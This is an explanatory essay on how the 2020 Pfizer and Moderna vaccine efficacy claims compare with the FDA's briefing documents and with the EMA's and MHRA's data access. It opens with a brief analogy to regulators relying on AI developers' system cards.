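# Company press releases and regulators' reviews of COVID-19 vaccine trials, and what they suggest about evidence from AI developers

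## What does a vaccine trial measure, and who sees which data?

In November 2020 three drug companies announced in press releases that their COVID-19 vaccines worked. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech made their announcement on 9 November, and Moderna and AstraZeneca followed later that month. Regulators did not publish reviews of the trials until weeks after the announcements. In the meantime governments, doctors and the public had to trust the headline efficacy percentage each company reported.

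Officials who oversee artificial intelligence are often in a similar position, since much of what they know about a new model comes from its system card, the developer's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The vaccine trials are a useful comparison because regulators later published detailed reviews, so anyone can compare the first claims with fuller evidence. To do that, readers need to know roughly what the percentage means and how much the data are summarised between a participant falling ill and a headline reporting the result.

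### How a trial counts cases

Pfizer's trial is a useful example because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020) described it in detail in a briefing document for outside advisers in December 2020. The trial randomly assigned 43,651 people, half to two injections of the vaccine and half to two injections of salt water (the placebo), 21 days apart. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were nearly identical. Among the roughly 40,000 people who completed the course as planned, the average age was 50.3 in the vaccine group and 50.1 in the placebo group, and 46.3% and 46.0% respectively had a condition that raises the risk of severe COVID-19. Randomisation also tends to even out things that nobody measured, such as how often people went to crowded places.

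The trial was also blinded, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine. If people had known they had the vaccine, they might have taken more risks or ignored a cough that a placebo recipient would have reported.

A participant counted as a "case" only if they had at least one of nine listed symptoms (such as fever, a new cough, loss of taste or smell, or diarrhoea) and tested positive for the virus within four days of the symptomatic period. Anyone who developed a respiratory illness made an extra visit and gave a nasal swab, which a central laboratory normally tested. The main analysis included only cases from seven days after the second dose onwards, and excluded people with signs of an earlier infection.

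These choices determine what the final percentage measures. A person who caught the virus without symptoms did not count as a case, and the FDA said it could not yet judge protection against asymptomatic infection or transmission. A person with a sore throat and no positive test did not count either. The FDA counted 3,410 such "suspected but unconfirmed" illnesses, 1,594 in the vaccine group and 1,816 in the placebo group. That is far more than the number of confirmed cases, though a large number is unsurprising because many other infections cause a sore throat.

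In trials like this one, the main analysis is timed by the number of cases rather than by date. Nobody could know in the summer of 2020 how fast the virus would spread around the trial sites, and a trial of 44,000 people can't measure efficacy if none of them falls ill. Pfizer planned its main analysis for when 164 participants had confirmed cases. The trial was to continue after that, as participants had signed up for about 26 months.

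### From cases to a percentage

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine lowers the rate of disease relative to the control group:

efficacy = 1 − (case rate in vaccine group ÷ case rate in control group)

The rates use person-years, the total time that participants were followed. One person followed for a year, or two people for six months each, make one person-year. In Pfizer's main analysis, there were 8 cases in 2,214 person-years in the vaccine group and 162 cases in 2,222 person-years in the placebo group.

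- Vaccine group: 8 ÷ 2.214 = 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years
- Placebo group: 162 ÷ 2.222 = 72.9 cases per 1,000 person-years
- Efficacy: 1 − (3.6 ÷ 72.9) = 0.950, or 95.0%

The 95% figure compares illness in the vaccinated and placebo groups over the weeks they were observed. It does not mean that 5% of vaccinated people fall ill, though people often misread it that way. In the vaccinated group, 8 of 17,411 participants fell ill (about one in 2,200), against 162 of 17,511 in the placebo group (about one in 108). Both risks were small because the observation was short, averaging about six and a half weeks per participant (person-years divided by participants).

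The efficacy estimate depends partly on chance. Of the trial's 170 cases, 8 were in the vaccine group, or 4.7%; with a useless vaccine, the share would be about half. A rerun of the same trial with 170 cases might well have found 5 or 12 in the vaccine group. A count of 8 is reasonably compatible with true shares from about 2% to about 9%. The formula converts those shares to efficacies of 97.9% and 90.0%, and the range between them is the 95% confidence interval. Statisticians set its width so that, over many trials, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

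The FDA's document gives a second range for the same result, 90.3% to 97.6%. This is a credible interval, from a Bayesian calculation that combines the case counts with a starting assumption about how well the vaccine works. Both ranges are correct, and with this many cases they hardly differ.

The lower end of the interval matters most for a decision. The FDA had told companies that it expected a vaccine to show an efficacy of at least 50%, with an interval whose lower end lay above 30%. Pfizer's overall result cleared that bar easily. Smaller groups within the trial are another matter, as the breakdown by age makes plain. (It includes people with an earlier infection, hence the slightly higher totals.)

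| Age group | Cases, vaccine | Cases, placebo | Efficacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 9 | 169 | 94.6% | 89.6% to 97.6% |
| 18 to 64 | 8 | 149 | 94.6% | 89.1% to 97.7% |
| 65 to 74 | 1 | 14 | 92.9% | 53.2% to 99.8% |
| 75 and over | 0 | 5 | 100% | −12.1% to 100% |
| 16 to 17 | 0 | 1 | 100% | −3,969.9% to 100% |

A negative efficacy would mean that vaccinated people fell ill more often than those given the placebo. The five cases among people over 75 cannot rule this out on their own, although the results of the whole trial make it implausible. If the vaccine did nothing, all five cases would still occur in the placebo group about one time in 32. The age group's roughly 1,600 participants do not help much, because precision depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of people. An announcement that a vaccine was "100% effective" in a subgroup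 may be based on five cases or even one.

### Early looks, and who is in the count

An interim analysis is a planned look at the results before the trial has gathered all its cases. Pfizer's plan allowed for analyses at 62, 92 and 120 cases. The company had also planned one at 32 cases but dropped it after talks with the FDA, according to its November press release (Pfizer, 2020). By the end of those talks the trial had reached 94 cases, so the first analysis included all 94.

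Statisticians fix these looks in advance because each extra look is another chance for a weak vaccine to seem strong. A company free to check its results every week could stop in a lucky week. Even a planned interim analysis has fewer cases than the primary analysis, the planned main one, so its interval is wider. Pfizer called its primary analysis the final analysis. It used data up to 14 November, by which time there were 170 cases.

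The company must stay blind while its trial runs, so a monitoring board of independent experts reviews the unblinded results as they accumulate. (Pfizer called its board a Data Monitoring Committee; many trials use "data and safety monitoring board", or DSMB.) The board can recommend stopping the trial for ethical or scientific reasons, but the company decides. An unblinded team supported Pfizer's board by reviewing severe COVID-19 cases as they arrived, in case the vaccine made the disease worse. A rule written in advance called for a halt if the vaccine group had so many of the severe cases that chance would produce such a split 5% of the time or less.

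The percentage also depends on whom the analysis includes. Pfizer's main analysis covered participants who had followed the protocol, the trial's written plan. It excluded 3,374 of the 43,651 participants, mostly because they had missed the second dose or received it outside the permitted window. Such exclusions happen after randomisation, so they can undo the balance it created between the groups. In one category, "other important protocol deviations", the analysis excluded 311 people from the vaccine group but only 60 from the placebo group.

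The remedy is to repeat the analysis on everyone who received a dose. Counting again from seven days after the second dose, there were 9 cases in the vaccine group and 172 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.8%, so the exclusions had made almost no difference. Counting from the first dose, there were 50 cases and 275, an efficacy of 82.0%. Most of the additional cases in the vaccine group (39) occurred between the two doses, when protection was still building up. The 95% and 82% figures are both accurate, and they differ because they count cases from different points in the same trial.

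### The layers of evidence

A reader cannot make any of these checks with only a percentage. More detailed data allow more checks, but much of the detail is lost each time the data are summarised. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report from a US advisory body, describes most of the stages between the raw data and the briefest summaries.

The lowest level of trial data is the participant records, which contain clinic notes, laboratory results, scans, and what people reported about their own symptoms. Staff at the trial sites keep these records. The company's monitors compare them with the trial's database, and a regulator's inspectors can ask to see them, but hardly anyone reads them all.

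The company uses these records to build the patient-level data, an electronic file with entries for every participant. Staff make many small decisions in the process, such as how to interpret a scan, how to code a symptom, or whether an illness meets the definition of a case. Others then correct inconsistent entries, calculate new variables and lock the file. The codes that show which treatment each participant received are normally added only after that. A statistician with patient-level data can redo the whole analysis, move the starting date or put the excluded people back in. The Institute of Medicine warned, though, that errors or biases in the processing will not necessarily show in the finished file, and cited cases in which auditors who went back to the original records found serious errors and even fraud. The Institute uses "raw data" only for those original records, but in arguments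 about regulators people commonly use the term for the patient-level file, which has already been processed. The company holds this file and the FDA normally receives it, whereas applicants to the EU's regulator have normally submitted aggregated results.

The clinical study report comes next. This is a long document in which the company sets out the trial's methods, planned analyses and full record of adverse events, mostly in summary tables. Regulators who receive it can look for gaps and contradictions and ask the company for further analyses, but they cannot recalculate a result from a table of totals.

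Regulators then write assessments of their own. Three agencies matter most for the vaccines of 2020:

- The FDA decides whether a vaccine may go on sale in the United States, and in an emergency it can authorise temporary use before full approval.
- The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union and advises the European Commission, which grants the authorisation.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the United Kingdom's regulator.

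The FDA's outside advisers debated Pfizer's vaccine on a public livestream on 10 December, after Britain had already approved it. Ahmed (2020), reporting for a news service, wrote that no other regulator matched this openness. The FDA's briefing document for the meeting includes tables from the company and tables the agency produced itself, some of which are labelled as the agency's own. Regulators can later publish more specialised documents, such as the FDA's *Statistical Review* of the application for a full licence that Pfizer submitted in May 2021. A regulator's assessment gives the public a second opinion from people who have seen more data than they publish, but outsiders still have to trust the agency's choice of what to examine and what to publish.

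Journal articles reach a wider audience, but according to the Institute of Medicine they contain only a small subset of the data that a trial collects and analyses, and peer reviewers usually work from the manuscript without the patient-level data. An article also covers only the data collected up to a certain date. A later paper on Pfizer's trial, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), notes that no data beyond two months after vaccination were available when regulators first authorised the vaccine.

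The press release contains the least data and, in November 2020, it was also the first to appear. Pfizer reported 94 cases and an efficacy "above 90%", but gave no confidence interval, no breakdown by age, and no count of cases in each group. By the formula, if the two groups had equal follow-up, an efficacy above 90% meant that at most 8 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. A split of 8 to 86 would give a confidence interval from roughly 81% to 96%. Readers could not tell from the release whether the vaccine group had 8 cases or fewer.

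## What did the FDA's review add to Pfizer's and Moderna's announcements?

On 18 November 2020, nine days after its first announcement, Pfizer published the results of its final analysis. This time Pfizer (2020) gave an exact efficacy of 95% and the split of cases between the groups. Moderna announced an efficacy of 94.5% and then 94.1%, both in the second half of November. The FDA's reviews of the two trials, published in December, supported the headline percentages. The reviews mostly added caveats, because several of the companies' other claims rested on very few cases and two months of data left a lot unknown.

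The FDA (2020) published a separate briefing document on Moderna's trial. The table combines its figures with those for Pfizer's.

| Analysis | Data up to | Cases, vaccine v placebo | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, interim | 4 November | 94 in total | above 90% | none given |
| Pfizer, final | 14 November | 8 v 162 | 95.0% | 90.3% to 97.6% |
| Moderna, interim | 7 November | 5 v 90 | 94.5% | 86.5% to 97.8% |
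| Moderna, final | 21 November | 11 v 185 | 94.1% | 89.3% to 96.8% |

The two companies' percentages measure slightly different things. Pfizer counted cases from seven days after the second dose and Moderna from 14 days. In Pfizer's trial, a participant with a sore throat and a positive test counted as a case. Moderna's trial required two general symptoms, such as a sore throat and a fever, or one respiratory sign, such as a cough. Given these differences and the width of the intervals, the gap between 95.0% and 94.1% is no reason to prefer one vaccine over the other.

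### What the FDA asked for

US law sets a fairly low bar for emergency authorisation. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that a product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. Because millions of healthy people would take a COVID-19 vaccine, the agency asked for more, including at least one large trial with clear evidence of safety and efficacy. Its guidance of June 2020 set the 50% efficacy threshold. In October it added that it expected a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose.

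The FDA gave two reasons for choosing two months. Harms that a vaccine might plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks of an injection, so most should have appeared by then. Two months was also the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. Pfizer announced its efficacy result on 9 November but did not apply until 20 November, largely because it was waiting for enough participants to reach the two-month mark.

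Only part of the trial met the FDA's expectation of a median follow-up of at least two months. Pfizer enrolled about 30,000 people and several months later began to enrol around 14,000 more, so the median for the whole trial was under two months. The FDA accepted an analysis of the 37,586 participants who had enrolled by 9 October. Of the vaccine recipients among them, 50.6% had reached two months of follow-up. In its release of 18 November, Pfizer stated only that the companies had achieved the safety milestone, which was true of this group.

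Companies send the FDA summary tables and electronic datasets, and staff run their own analyses. In the Pfizer document, the tables labelled as the FDA's own cover participants' characteristics and many adverse events (any medical problems after an injection, whatever the cause). Staff also used the agency's software to search the adverse events for groups of related terms, since a disease might be hard to spot if doctors at different sites had described it differently. The main efficacy tables aren't labelled as the FDA's, and the document contains no statement that staff recalculated the 95% efficacy figure. The FDA was more explicit about Moderna's trial, stating that it had "completed its independent validation and evaluation of the datasets" behind the interim analysis.

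The last stage is the public meeting of the outside advisers, the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC). The Pfizer document went online on the morning of 8 December, two days before the meeting. Oakes (2020) reported in *VRBPAC to hear of high* that the FDA's assessment largely matched the companies'. Ahmed wrote that such an upbeat document left little serious doubt about the result of the vote. BioNTech (2020) announced that the advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour. Such votes do not bind the FDA, but it generally follows them, according to its *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee December 17, 2020 Meeting Announcement* (2020). The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, three weeks after the application.

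### Severe disease and the first dose

Pfizer's second release reported ten severe cases in the trial, nine in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group. The release did not give a starting point for this count. Readers might have assumed that it began seven days after the second dose, as the count behind the 95% figure did. The FDA's tables show that the ten cases were counted from the first dose, and that the main analysis, which used the later starting point, included four severe cases.

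| Severe cases counted from | Participants | Vaccine v placebo | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | Everyone dosed | 1 v 9 | 88.9% | 20.1% to 99.7% |
| 7 days after second dose | Everyone dosed | 1 v 4 | 75.0% | −152.6% to 99.5% |
| 7 days after second dose | Main analysis | 1 v 3 | 66.4% | −124.8% to 96.3% |

To count as a success against severe disease, the trial's plan required a probability above 98.6% that the vaccine's true efficacy was more than 30%. The result in the bottom row did not meet that requirement. Pfizer's headline that the vaccine had met all its *primary* efficacy endpoints was still accurate, because severe disease was a secondary endpoint. But Pfizer did not mention the missed requirement in the release.

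We can learn very little about the vaccine from the failed test, because the trial had too few severe cases to pass it. Even if all four had been in the placebo group, the trial's own method would have given a probability of about 96%, which is still too low to pass.

The descriptions of individual patients are more informative. The vaccinated participant's case counted as severe because of a blood oxygen level of 93%, exactly at the threshold, and the participant did not go to hospital or seek further care. Seven of the nine placebo participants went to hospital, three of them to intensive care. The FDA thought the split suggested protection against severe disease, but that the small number of cases limited any conclusion. That seems right, and it is a weaker claim than a reader would probably have inferred from "nine against one".

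The release and the FDA's document also differed on the first dose. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, said in the release that the vaccine could achieve a high rate of protection "very fast after the first 30 µg dose". The FDA's document shows 39 cases between the two doses in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 52.4% (interval 29.5% to 68.4%).

The 52.4% figure is an average over two different periods. For about 14 days after the first injection, people in both groups fell ill at a similar rate. After that, cases built up faster in the placebo group. In the week after the second dose, there were 2 cases in the vaccine group and 21 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 90.5%. That was likely too soon for the second dose to account for all of the protection. So Sahin was probably right that protection began early. But the trial could not show how long a single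 dose would protect anyone, because most participants had their second dose three weeks after the first and there was no single-dose group for comparison. The FDA wrote that the 52.4% figure could not support a conclusion about one dose.

### "Consistent" across groups

Pfizer described efficacy as consistent across age, gender, race and ethnicity, and as over 94% in adults over 65. The FDA's estimates are high for most groups, but some of the intervals are very wide. Among Black participants, there were no cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group, so the estimate is 100%, with an interval from 30.4% to 100%. Among Asian participants, there was one case in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group, so the estimate is 74.4%, with an interval from −158.7% to 99.5%. The figure for over-65s is more precise, with an interval from roughly 67% to 99.9%, because it is based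 on more cases, one in the vaccine group and 19 in the placebo group.

Calling these results "consistent" is fair in the sense that no group clearly did worse, but the trial had not established high efficacy in every group.

Pfizer's claim about people who had already had the virus was the easiest to misread. The company reported 95% efficacy in people without an earlier infection, and also in "participants with and without prior SARS-CoV-2 infection". The second result is weak evidence that the vaccine helps people who have recovered from COVID-19, because only 3% of participants had signs of an earlier infection and the analysis pooled them with everyone else. Among that 3%, there was one case in the vaccine group and one in the placebo group from seven days after the second dose. The FDA concluded that the data were insufficient to judge the benefit for previously infected people, though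 it thought they might benefit, since some placebo recipients had caught the virus again.

### Side effects

Pfizer's release summarized safety briefly. The monitoring board had reported no serious concerns, and the only severe reactions that affected at least 2% of participants were fatigue (3.8%) and headache (2.0%), both after the second dose.

The FDA's tables are consistent with those numbers and also cover milder reactions and differences by age. Across all degrees of severity, 84.1% of vaccine recipients had a reaction at the injection site, 62.9% had fatigue and 55.1% had a headache. Younger people fared worse. After the second dose, 15.8% of vaccinated people aged 18 to 55 had a fever and 45.0% took medicine for pain or fever. Severe fatigue affected 4.6% of them, compared with 2.8% of older recipients. The 3.8% in the release was an average across both age groups.

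The document also covers rarer events, including four cases of Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the facial muscles. All four were in vaccine recipients and began 3, 9, 37 and 48 days after vaccination. If the vaccine had no effect on Bell's palsy, all four cases would still occur in the vaccine group by chance one time in 16, and a large trial tracks so many conditions that a few such splits are likely. The FDA found that the rate was no higher than in the general population. It saw no clear basis for concluding that the vaccine caused the cases but said it would recommend surveillance.

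Moderna's trial then had three cases of facial paralysis (Bell's palsy) in the vaccine group and one in the placebo group, bringing the total for the two trials to seven against one. If the vaccines had no effect on the risk, a split at least this lopsided towards the vaccine groups would happen by chance about one time in 28. This figure exaggerates the evidence because Bell's palsy was chosen for the calculation after the results were known, but it does support the FDA's decision to keep watching for cases.

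Other imbalances in Pfizer's trial were easier to interpret. Sixty-four vaccine recipients reported swollen lymph nodes, compared with six in the placebo group, and the FDA considered a link plausible. Eight vaccine recipients and four placebo recipients had appendicitis, a difference the agency attributed to chance. FDA staff also reviewed the serious events that trial doctors had attributed to the vaccine or the injection, and judged that two, a shoulder injury and a case of swollen lymph nodes, were possibly related. Pfizer had not accepted the link in the lymph node case.

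None of this gave much warning of severe allergic reactions, because re-analysis cannot find a harm too rare to show up in the trial. The FDA's software search had found a slight excess of allergy-type events, 137 in the vaccine group against 111 in the placebo group. Then, while the US review was still under way, two people in Britain had severe allergic reactions on the first day of public vaccination. An FDA official told the advisers' meeting that the label would advise people with a history of severe allergies not to take the vaccine, according to *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA’s VRBPAC* (2020), a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

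### The dispute over unconfirmed cases

Some readers were suspicious of two features of the Pfizer document. The smaller was the uneven number of people excluded for "other important protocol deviations", 311 in the vaccine group against 60 in the placebo group. The FDA's document doesn't list those deviations, and in principle a company could improve its result by excluding vaccinated people who had fallen ill. The 94.8% analysis, which put the excluded people back in, is a good test of this. It has three more cases in the placebo group than the matching analysis without them, and no more in the vaccine group, so if anything the exclusions made the vaccine look very slightly worse.

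The larger dispute concerned the 3,410 "suspected but unconfirmed" illnesses (1,594 in the vaccine group against 1,816 in the placebo group). Peter Doshi, an editor at the medical journal *The BMJ*, argued that they cast doubt on the 95% figure. The number is alarming at first sight because, if every one of these illnesses was COVID-19, adding them to the confirmed cases gives 1,602 against 1,978, and efficacy falls to about 19%. Vaccine side effects can resemble COVID-19, so it makes sense to leave out illnesses in the week after an injection (409 against 287), which raises efficacy to about 29%.

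However, this would mean that the trial's testing had missed more than nine in ten real cases. It is far more likely that most of the 3,410 people had colds or other infections, which a COVID-19 vaccine does not prevent. Adding unrelated illnesses to both groups pushes any efficacy figure towards zero. For example, if someone counted 1,000 sprained ankles in each group as cases, the totals would be 1,008 against 1,162 and the vaccine would seem 13% effective.

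A more modest version of the criticism is harder to dismiss. Some of the 3,410 probably did have COVID-19 but had a false negative test or no valid test. If the trial missed the same share of cases in both groups, the efficacy estimate would not change, because the ratio of cases between the groups would stay the same. The estimate would be too high if the vaccine reduced the amount of virus in the nose and swabs therefore missed a larger share of cases in the vaccinated group. Outsiders could not investigate this because the FDA's document does not show how many of the 3,410 tested negative and how many went untested.

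Outside the week after an injection, the published numbers show 1,185 unconfirmed illnesses in the vaccine group and 1,529 in the placebo group. The gap of 344 is much too large to be chance. One explanation, which would count in the vaccine's favour, is that some of these illnesses were undetected COVID-19 and the vaccine prevented many such cases. Another is that people who guessed from side effects that they had received the vaccine were less likely to report a cough. Both could be true, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Patient-level data, with each person's symptoms, test dates and results, would have settled much of the argument.

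The FDA discussed these illnesses because side effects that resembled COVID-19 could have gone unrecorded. Under the trial's rules, suspected COVID-19 counted as an adverse event only if it was serious. Staff read the case histories of the two serious unconfirmed illnesses, both in vaccinated men. One, aged 66, fell ill 28 days after his second dose and tested negative several times over ten days, and the FDA thought it highly unlikely that he had COVID-19. The other, aged 36, developed a fever on the day of his second dose. The agency could not tell whether he had a reaction to the vaccine, a missed case of COVID-19 or an unrelated infection. Overall, it was not concerned that the rule had hidden important harms. It did not discuss the effect on the efficacy estimate.

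### What remained unknown

Pfizer's releases have no equivalent of the document's section on unknowns. Pink Sheet (2020), a trade publication, said before the meeting that there were many unknowns. The releases did include a long legal warning about risks and uncertainties, but it was written for investors and covered matters such as supply agreements and competitors.

The FDA's list was more useful to a doctor or a health ministry. The agency could not assess protection beyond two months. The trial had too few people with weakened immune systems to judge efficacy for them, and there were no efficacy data for children under 16 and too little data to judge safety in pregnancy. The trial had not confirmed that the vaccine prevented deaths, although the FDA noted that vaccines that prevent other diseases, such as influenza, also prevent deaths from them. The agency also warned that mutations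 in the virus's spike protein, which the vaccine is based on, could make the trial's results less applicable over time.

Some of these questions needed a placebo group, which would be harder to keep after authorisation because its members would have good reason to want the vaccine. Pfizer proposed to tell participants which injection they had received, on request, as soon as they became eligible for vaccination under national or local recommendations. It also proposed offering the vaccine to all remaining placebo recipients six months after their second dose. The FDA had written that it did not regard authorisation in itself as grounds for ending blinded follow-up. Keeping the placebo group longer would provide better data, but it would also leave volunteers without a vaccine that appeared to work.

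### Moderna's late data

The FDA's review of Moderna's vaccine shows how much an estimate for a subgroup can change with two more weeks of data. At the interim analysis, among participants aged 65 and over, there were no cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group, an apparent efficacy of 100%. At the final analysis, the estimate for this age group was 86.4%, with a confidence interval from 61.4% to 95.5%. The estimate for all participants changed only slightly, from 94.5% to 94.1%.

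Moderna had much stronger evidence than Pfizer that its vaccine prevented severe disease. The FDA reported 11 severe cases in Moderna's trial at the interim analysis and 30 at the final one, all in the placebo group. If the vaccine had no effect, the chance of all 30 being in that group would be about one in a billion. Both companies' trials used the same basic definition of a severe case. Readers who knew only that both companies had reported fewer severe cases among vaccinated people would have missed how much stronger Moderna's evidence was.

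The timing of Moderna's application also put time pressure on the FDA's own checks. Moderna applied on 30 November with interim results. The median follow-up after the second dose was then seven weeks, and only 25.3% of participants had reached two months, so the application fell short of the FDA's expectation for follow-up. Moderna sent tables from the final efficacy analysis on 4 December, then the datasets and updated safety results on 7 December. The new data raised the median follow-up to nine weeks.

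FDA staff validated the new datasets by 8 December, but the agency acknowledged that it had not verified them as fully as the earlier ones. It had verified the most important items, including the primary efficacy result, the severe cases and the serious adverse events. So the FDA reviewed the data that met the two-month expectation less fully than the earlier data, which fell short of it. Headlines such as BioPharma-Reporter's *FDA analysis confirms Moderna COVID-19 vaccine is safe and efficacious* (2020) did not make that distinction.

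The agency's justification was that the two sets of results agreed, which is persuasive for efficacy. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 6 cases in the vaccine group and 95 in the placebo group, an efficacy of about 94% from cases that were not in the first analysis. The agreement is less reassuring about rare or delayed harms, where a few extra weeks could matter and a few misclassified events could change the conclusions. The advisers still backed Moderna's vaccine at their 17 December meeting (RAPS, 2020). The FDA could check the late results only because Moderna had sent the datasets as well as the tables.

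## Did the EMA and the MHRA examine raw data as the FDA did?

The agencies' own documents support, with some limits, the claim that the FDA re-analysed the raw data from the vaccine trials. They don't support the same claim about the EMA and the MHRA, though people often make it about all three. The claim confuses having the power to demand patient-level data with receiving them and re-analysing them. A regulator can have the power and not use it, or receive the files and not open them.

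| | FDA | EMA | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can obtain patient-level data | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Received them for the COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Unclear; not normally part of an application | Unclear |
| Re-analysed them | Yes, though not necessarily every result | Unclear; not normally part of an assessment | Unclear |

The distinction matters for checking the effect of the uneven exclusions from Pfizer's main analysis. A regulator with the power to demand more can ask Pfizer to put those people back and report the new efficacy, but one that holds the datasets can do the calculation itself without telling the company what it suspects.

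### What the FDA requires

Under the FDA's guidance on standardised study data, a company applying for full approval must submit electronic datasets for any trial that began after 17 December 2016. Tabulation datasets hold the observations roughly as the trial sites collected them, with a row for each swab, symptom or injection. The company uses these to build analysis datasets, which add the variables needed to calculate the results, such as whether a participant counts as a case from seven days after the second dose. The FDA also asks for a file that defines every variable and for the programs that produced the main efficacy results.

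With this package, a statistician can trace a case backwards, from the efficacy figure to the swab result and its date.

The requirement covers full approval, not emergency authorisation, but FDA staff also had datasets for the Pfizer and Moderna reviews in 2020. The FDA did not state in its briefing document that anyone had recalculated Pfizer's 95% figure, so "re-analysed the raw data" is a little too broad even for the FDA.

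### How the EMA reviews a vaccine

National regulators do much of the EMA's scientific work. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), whose members come from EU countries, appoints two of its members to lead each assessment as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Their teams, based at their home agencies, read the company's file and write assessments. The committee then sends the company a list of questions, and the official timetable stops while the company prepares its answers. If the answers are incomplete, the committee sends a list of outstanding issues. The most serious questions, called "major objections", raise problems that rule out approval unless the company resolves them. Finally, the committee adopts an opinion, which goes to the European Commission.

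The official timetable has allowed 210 days for this. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the EMA used a rolling review, in which assessors examine batches of data as they arrive and send questions before the company completes its application. The review of Pfizer's vaccine began in early October 2020 with laboratory and animal studies, a month before anyone had an efficacy result.

So part of the work was already done when Pfizer formally applied. Lythgoe and Middleton's *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals* gives 21 days from application to authorisation at the EMA (30 November to 21 December), the same as at the FDA. For Moderna's vaccine, it gives 37 days at the EMA and 18 at the FDA.

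Those counts are a poor guide to how thorough a review was. Canada's regulator took 61 days to authorise Pfizer's vaccine, nearly three times as long as the FDA, but did so two days earlier. Pfizer had filed in Canada on 9 October, while the trial was still running, so the Canadian count includes weeks of waiting for results. The EMA's count of 21 days excludes its rolling review.

### What arrives with a European application

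The EMA explained in *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022) that its committee's clinical assessment was "mainly based on data from clinical summaries" and on clinical study reports. Their format did not directly allow assessors to break the figures down or analyse them further. The agency contrasted this with the approach of regulators elsewhere "for whom raw data analysis forms part of the assessment process".

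"Aggregated" is a slight simplification. According to the EMA's web page *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies submit either clinical summaries or "individual patient data in PDF listings". A PDF listing is a long table with one or more lines for each participant. An assessor can look up one patient in it, but cannot easily recalculate an efficacy figure for tens of thousands of people. A European regulator might therefore hold records for every participant without being able to re-analyse the trial, which is one reason arguments about who "had the raw data" are hard to settle.

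The EMA had the legal power to request raw data. Under Article 7(c) of the EU regulation that governed its work, the committee could ask an applicant to supplement its file, including with raw data, and the company had to answer fully and promptly. More often, the assessors ask the company to run an extra analysis and send the result. In its *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025), the EMA treats this as the usual alternative to analysing the data itself.

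Asking the company works well when the assessors know what they want to see. They can request efficacy by age, or a count that includes the excluded participants, and a company that falsified the answer would be taking a serious legal risk. Asking works less well for mistakes nobody suspects. If a company's program has misclassified some cases, a new table from the same program will probably repeat the error. Each question also takes time to answer, so assessors have a reason to ask only the ones that seem important in advance, whereas a statistician with the datasets can follow up a hunch in an afternoon.

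It is less clear whether the EMA requested datasets for any COVID-19 vaccine. Its July 2022 notice described normal practice and mentioned no exception for these vaccines, but a general description does not rule out a single request. Supplying the data would have taken the companies only modest work, because Pfizer and Moderna had already prepared datasets for the FDA, and the EMA let companies follow the same data standards when it later began to accept patient-level data.

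The EMA also benefited somewhat, if indirectly, from the FDA's work. European assessors could read the FDA's briefing document on Pfizer's vaccine, published on 8 December, before making their own decision on 21 December. British regulators had decided on 2 December, before the document was published.

### The pilot

The EMA had long wanted more than summaries. Pink Sheet's *Sea change at EMA* describes an earlier plan to require raw data with every application "in a few years' time", so that the agency could re-analyse the data independently. The agency cited long-standing concern about how robust companies' own analyses were.

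The EMA later set up a voluntary pilot. It invited companies to express interest in July 2022 and was ready to receive the first datasets in September, nearly two years after the first COVID-19 vaccine decisions. It aimed for about ten applications over two years. An application could join only if both the company and the rapporteurs agreed. The rapporteurs chose the analyses, and their own teams, EMA staff or a contractor (the Danish Medicines Agency's data centre) would run them. The EMA shares its results with the company. It said in the 2022 notice that it would also ask companies to replicate those results, whereas regulators usually check companies' results.

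By December 2023 the pilot included five applications. The EMA then surveyed participants and published the results in an interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. Of those who answered, 83% saw added value for assessment in at least one area, such as understanding the file better or asking the company fewer questions, and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Inspectors can visit only a few sites, and patterns in the data can help them choose.

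These percentages are encouraging but weak evidence. The EMA did not give the number of respondents, which was probably small because there were only five applications, and the respondents had volunteered for the pilot. They reported that access was useful, but this does not show that it changed a decision. A list of errors that assessors found in the datasets and would have missed in the summaries would be more convincing, but the interim report does not include one.

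Participants thought statistical re-analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for products whose benefits and risks were hard to weigh. The EMA therefore proposed simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper analyses for selected ones. There was no sign that the extra tasks had harmed assessments, but expertise varied between national agencies, knowledge of the data standards was limited, and the network needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. An unexpected benefit was that regulators in countries outside the rapporteurs' teams also analysed the data and used the results in their comments.

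Even with a legal right to the data in 2020, the EMA would also have needed people who could work quickly with data from a trial of more than 40,000 participants. Three years later, it was still working out how many such people it had. The pilot would be unlikely to include an emergency application even now, since it gives priority to applications that are not on an accelerated timetable.

The EMA has since extended the pilot until further notice. Participation remains voluntary, but the agency can still request patient-level data for an application outside the pilot.

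### The European reform

A change in EU law may eventually make it routine for companies to submit such data. The European Commission proposed a reform of EU medicines legislation in April 2023. In its interim report on the pilot, the EMA wrote that the proposal provided for the "systematic submission" of clinical study data with initial applications. Companies would then send the datasets at the start, and assessors would no longer have to justify asking for them.

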